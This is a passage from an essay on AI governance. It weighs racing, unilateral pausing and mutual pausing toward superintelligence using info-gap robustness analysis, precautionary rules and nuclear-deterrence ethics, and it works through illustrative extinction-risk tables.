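Ben-Haim illustrates the method with Israel's decision to attack in June 1967. Holding back looked better on the available evidence, but that judgement was very uncertain, and holding back might have led to a much worse war. Attacking was the more robust choice if Israel could tolerate losses far enough above those it expected from attacking, while holding back was more robust if it could tolerate no more than those expected losses. Ben-Haim does not claim that Israel's leaders reasoned this way.

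Maximin picks the option with the least bad worst case, whereas this method starts from the result the planner needs. If the planner needs a better result than that worst case, an option with a worse one may be the better choice, provided it is more likely to deliver that result when the estimates are moderately wrong.

To apply the method to AI, suppose officials set a limit on the risk of extinction and then imagine larger and larger errors in the original table. Each step of error adds 1 percentage point to the risk from racing, because that risk depends partly on the officials' own project, which they can study. Each step adds 3 points to the risk after a lone pause, which depends on the rival, and 2 points to the risk after a mutual pause, which each side can partly check.

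| | Estimated risk of extinction | Steps of error before it passes 16% | Steps of error before it passes 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 15% | 1 | 10 |
| **Pause alone** | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| **Mutual pause** | 3% | 6.5 | 11 |

Pausing alone is twice as robust as racing if officials will tolerate a risk of up to 16 per cent, but only half as robust if they will tolerate up to 25 per cent. The mutual pause is the most robust option under both limits, though only narrowly at 25 per cent.

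This approach seems to need probabilities after all. Ben-Haim's examples concern amounts of destruction, and a government can decide to accept some amount to avoid a worse war. It can't do the same with extinction. All three policies could lead to extinction, so refusing to tolerate any possibility of it would rule them all out. Officials would have to limit the chance of extinction instead, which requires the probabilities they were trying to avoid.

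Officials also have to decide how quickly the errors grow for each policy, and Ben-Haim accepts that nobody knows how wrong the estimates are. The method doesn't show whether the limit should be 16 or 25 per cent, yet that choice reverses the advice about pausing alone. Officials can still use the method to find out whether a policy depends on a single estimate that could easily be wrong. The case for pausing alone depends on such an estimate, a guess about how another government will behave.

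### The precautionary rule

A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take a risk. Applied to AI, it forbids building superintelligence until there is good evidence that it would be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence takes this form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

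*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends conservative limits, arguing that developers should stop well before AI develops dangerous capabilities because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies a similarly strict standard to several possible futures. It concludes that light regulation and mutual threats of sabotage both carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and that the only acceptable course is to build the ability to shut down dangerous projects and to halt them.

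This approach makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as when stopping a year too late could mean losing everything and stopping a year too early would only lose a year of benefits. It also lets people who put the risk at 5 per cent and at 50 per cent agree on what to do, as long as both accept that nobody has shown the risk to be low.

The rule clearly forbids racing, but whether it requires or forbids pausing alone depends on how one reads it. If it concerns only a state's own actions, the state should pause regardless of what its rival does. In the table, pausing alone triples the chance of domination and removes only a third of the risk of extinction. If the rule concerns what might happen, it forbids pausing alone too, because nobody can show that the rival's AI would be safe. On this reading it also forbids the mutual pause, because of the 3 per cent risk,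 so it rejects every option and cannot help anyone to choose.

Supporters could permit any policy with a risk of extinction below, say, 5 per cent. Only the mutual pause would pass, but officials would need to estimate the risk to know that, and they would still have no guidance if their rival refused to join. A better reply is that the rule should bind all countries jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for global enforcement because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. This is a sensible basis for a treaty, but a government cannot use it to decide what to do before a treaty exists. A country that adopts a precautionary limit alone may even increase the danger, as the cap on monthly risk did when it raised the chance of catastrophe to 97 per cent.

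A strict limit can also conflict with staying ahead of a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below about 1 per cent and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without safety research, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet that limit. A laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety research would need about 17 of its 30 months to make the model safe enough.

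If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the same work would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A government that adopts a precautionary limit therefore still has to guess how long it will take to meet that limit.

### Which nuclear lessons carry over

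Hardin's distinction between disarming alone and disarming together applies even more strongly to AI. A state that disarmed alone could at least avoid a two-sided nuclear war, but one that pauses AI development alone can do little about its rival's AI. It needs the rival to stop too, both to protect itself and to maintain the balance of power. This is a reason to offer a mutual pause even if one expects the rival to refuse, since the state loses little by offering as long as it keeps working until the rival accepts.

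McMahan compares policies by how much each one changes the chance of both disasters, and his method also applies to AI. A unilateral pause does worse by this method than disarmament did, because it removes less of the risk of the worst outcome.

McMahan left room for a minimal deterrent as a possible middle course, and there may be a similar one for AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader stays ahead of a racing rival while putting 5 per cent of its computing power into making AI more capable, 25 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 41 per cent. That is higher than the 29 per cent for a 12-month pause, but the leader never has to stop completely.

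Goodin's argument that disarming spares a state from having to estimate the odds of a two-sided nuclear war does not apply to superintelligence. A state that gives up superintelligence still has to estimate how likely its rival is to build it and lose control of it, and it knows less about the rival's project than it would have known about its own.

Kavka held that his principle does not apply when the worse disaster is highly probable even under the policy it favours, and this limit carries over to AI. Someone who thinks a race has a 60 per cent chance of ending in extinction therefore cannot defend racing on the grounds that it gives a better chance of avoiding both disasters. On Kavka's view, such a person should care more about keeping the disaster small, which favours a pause if pausing would make extinction less likely.
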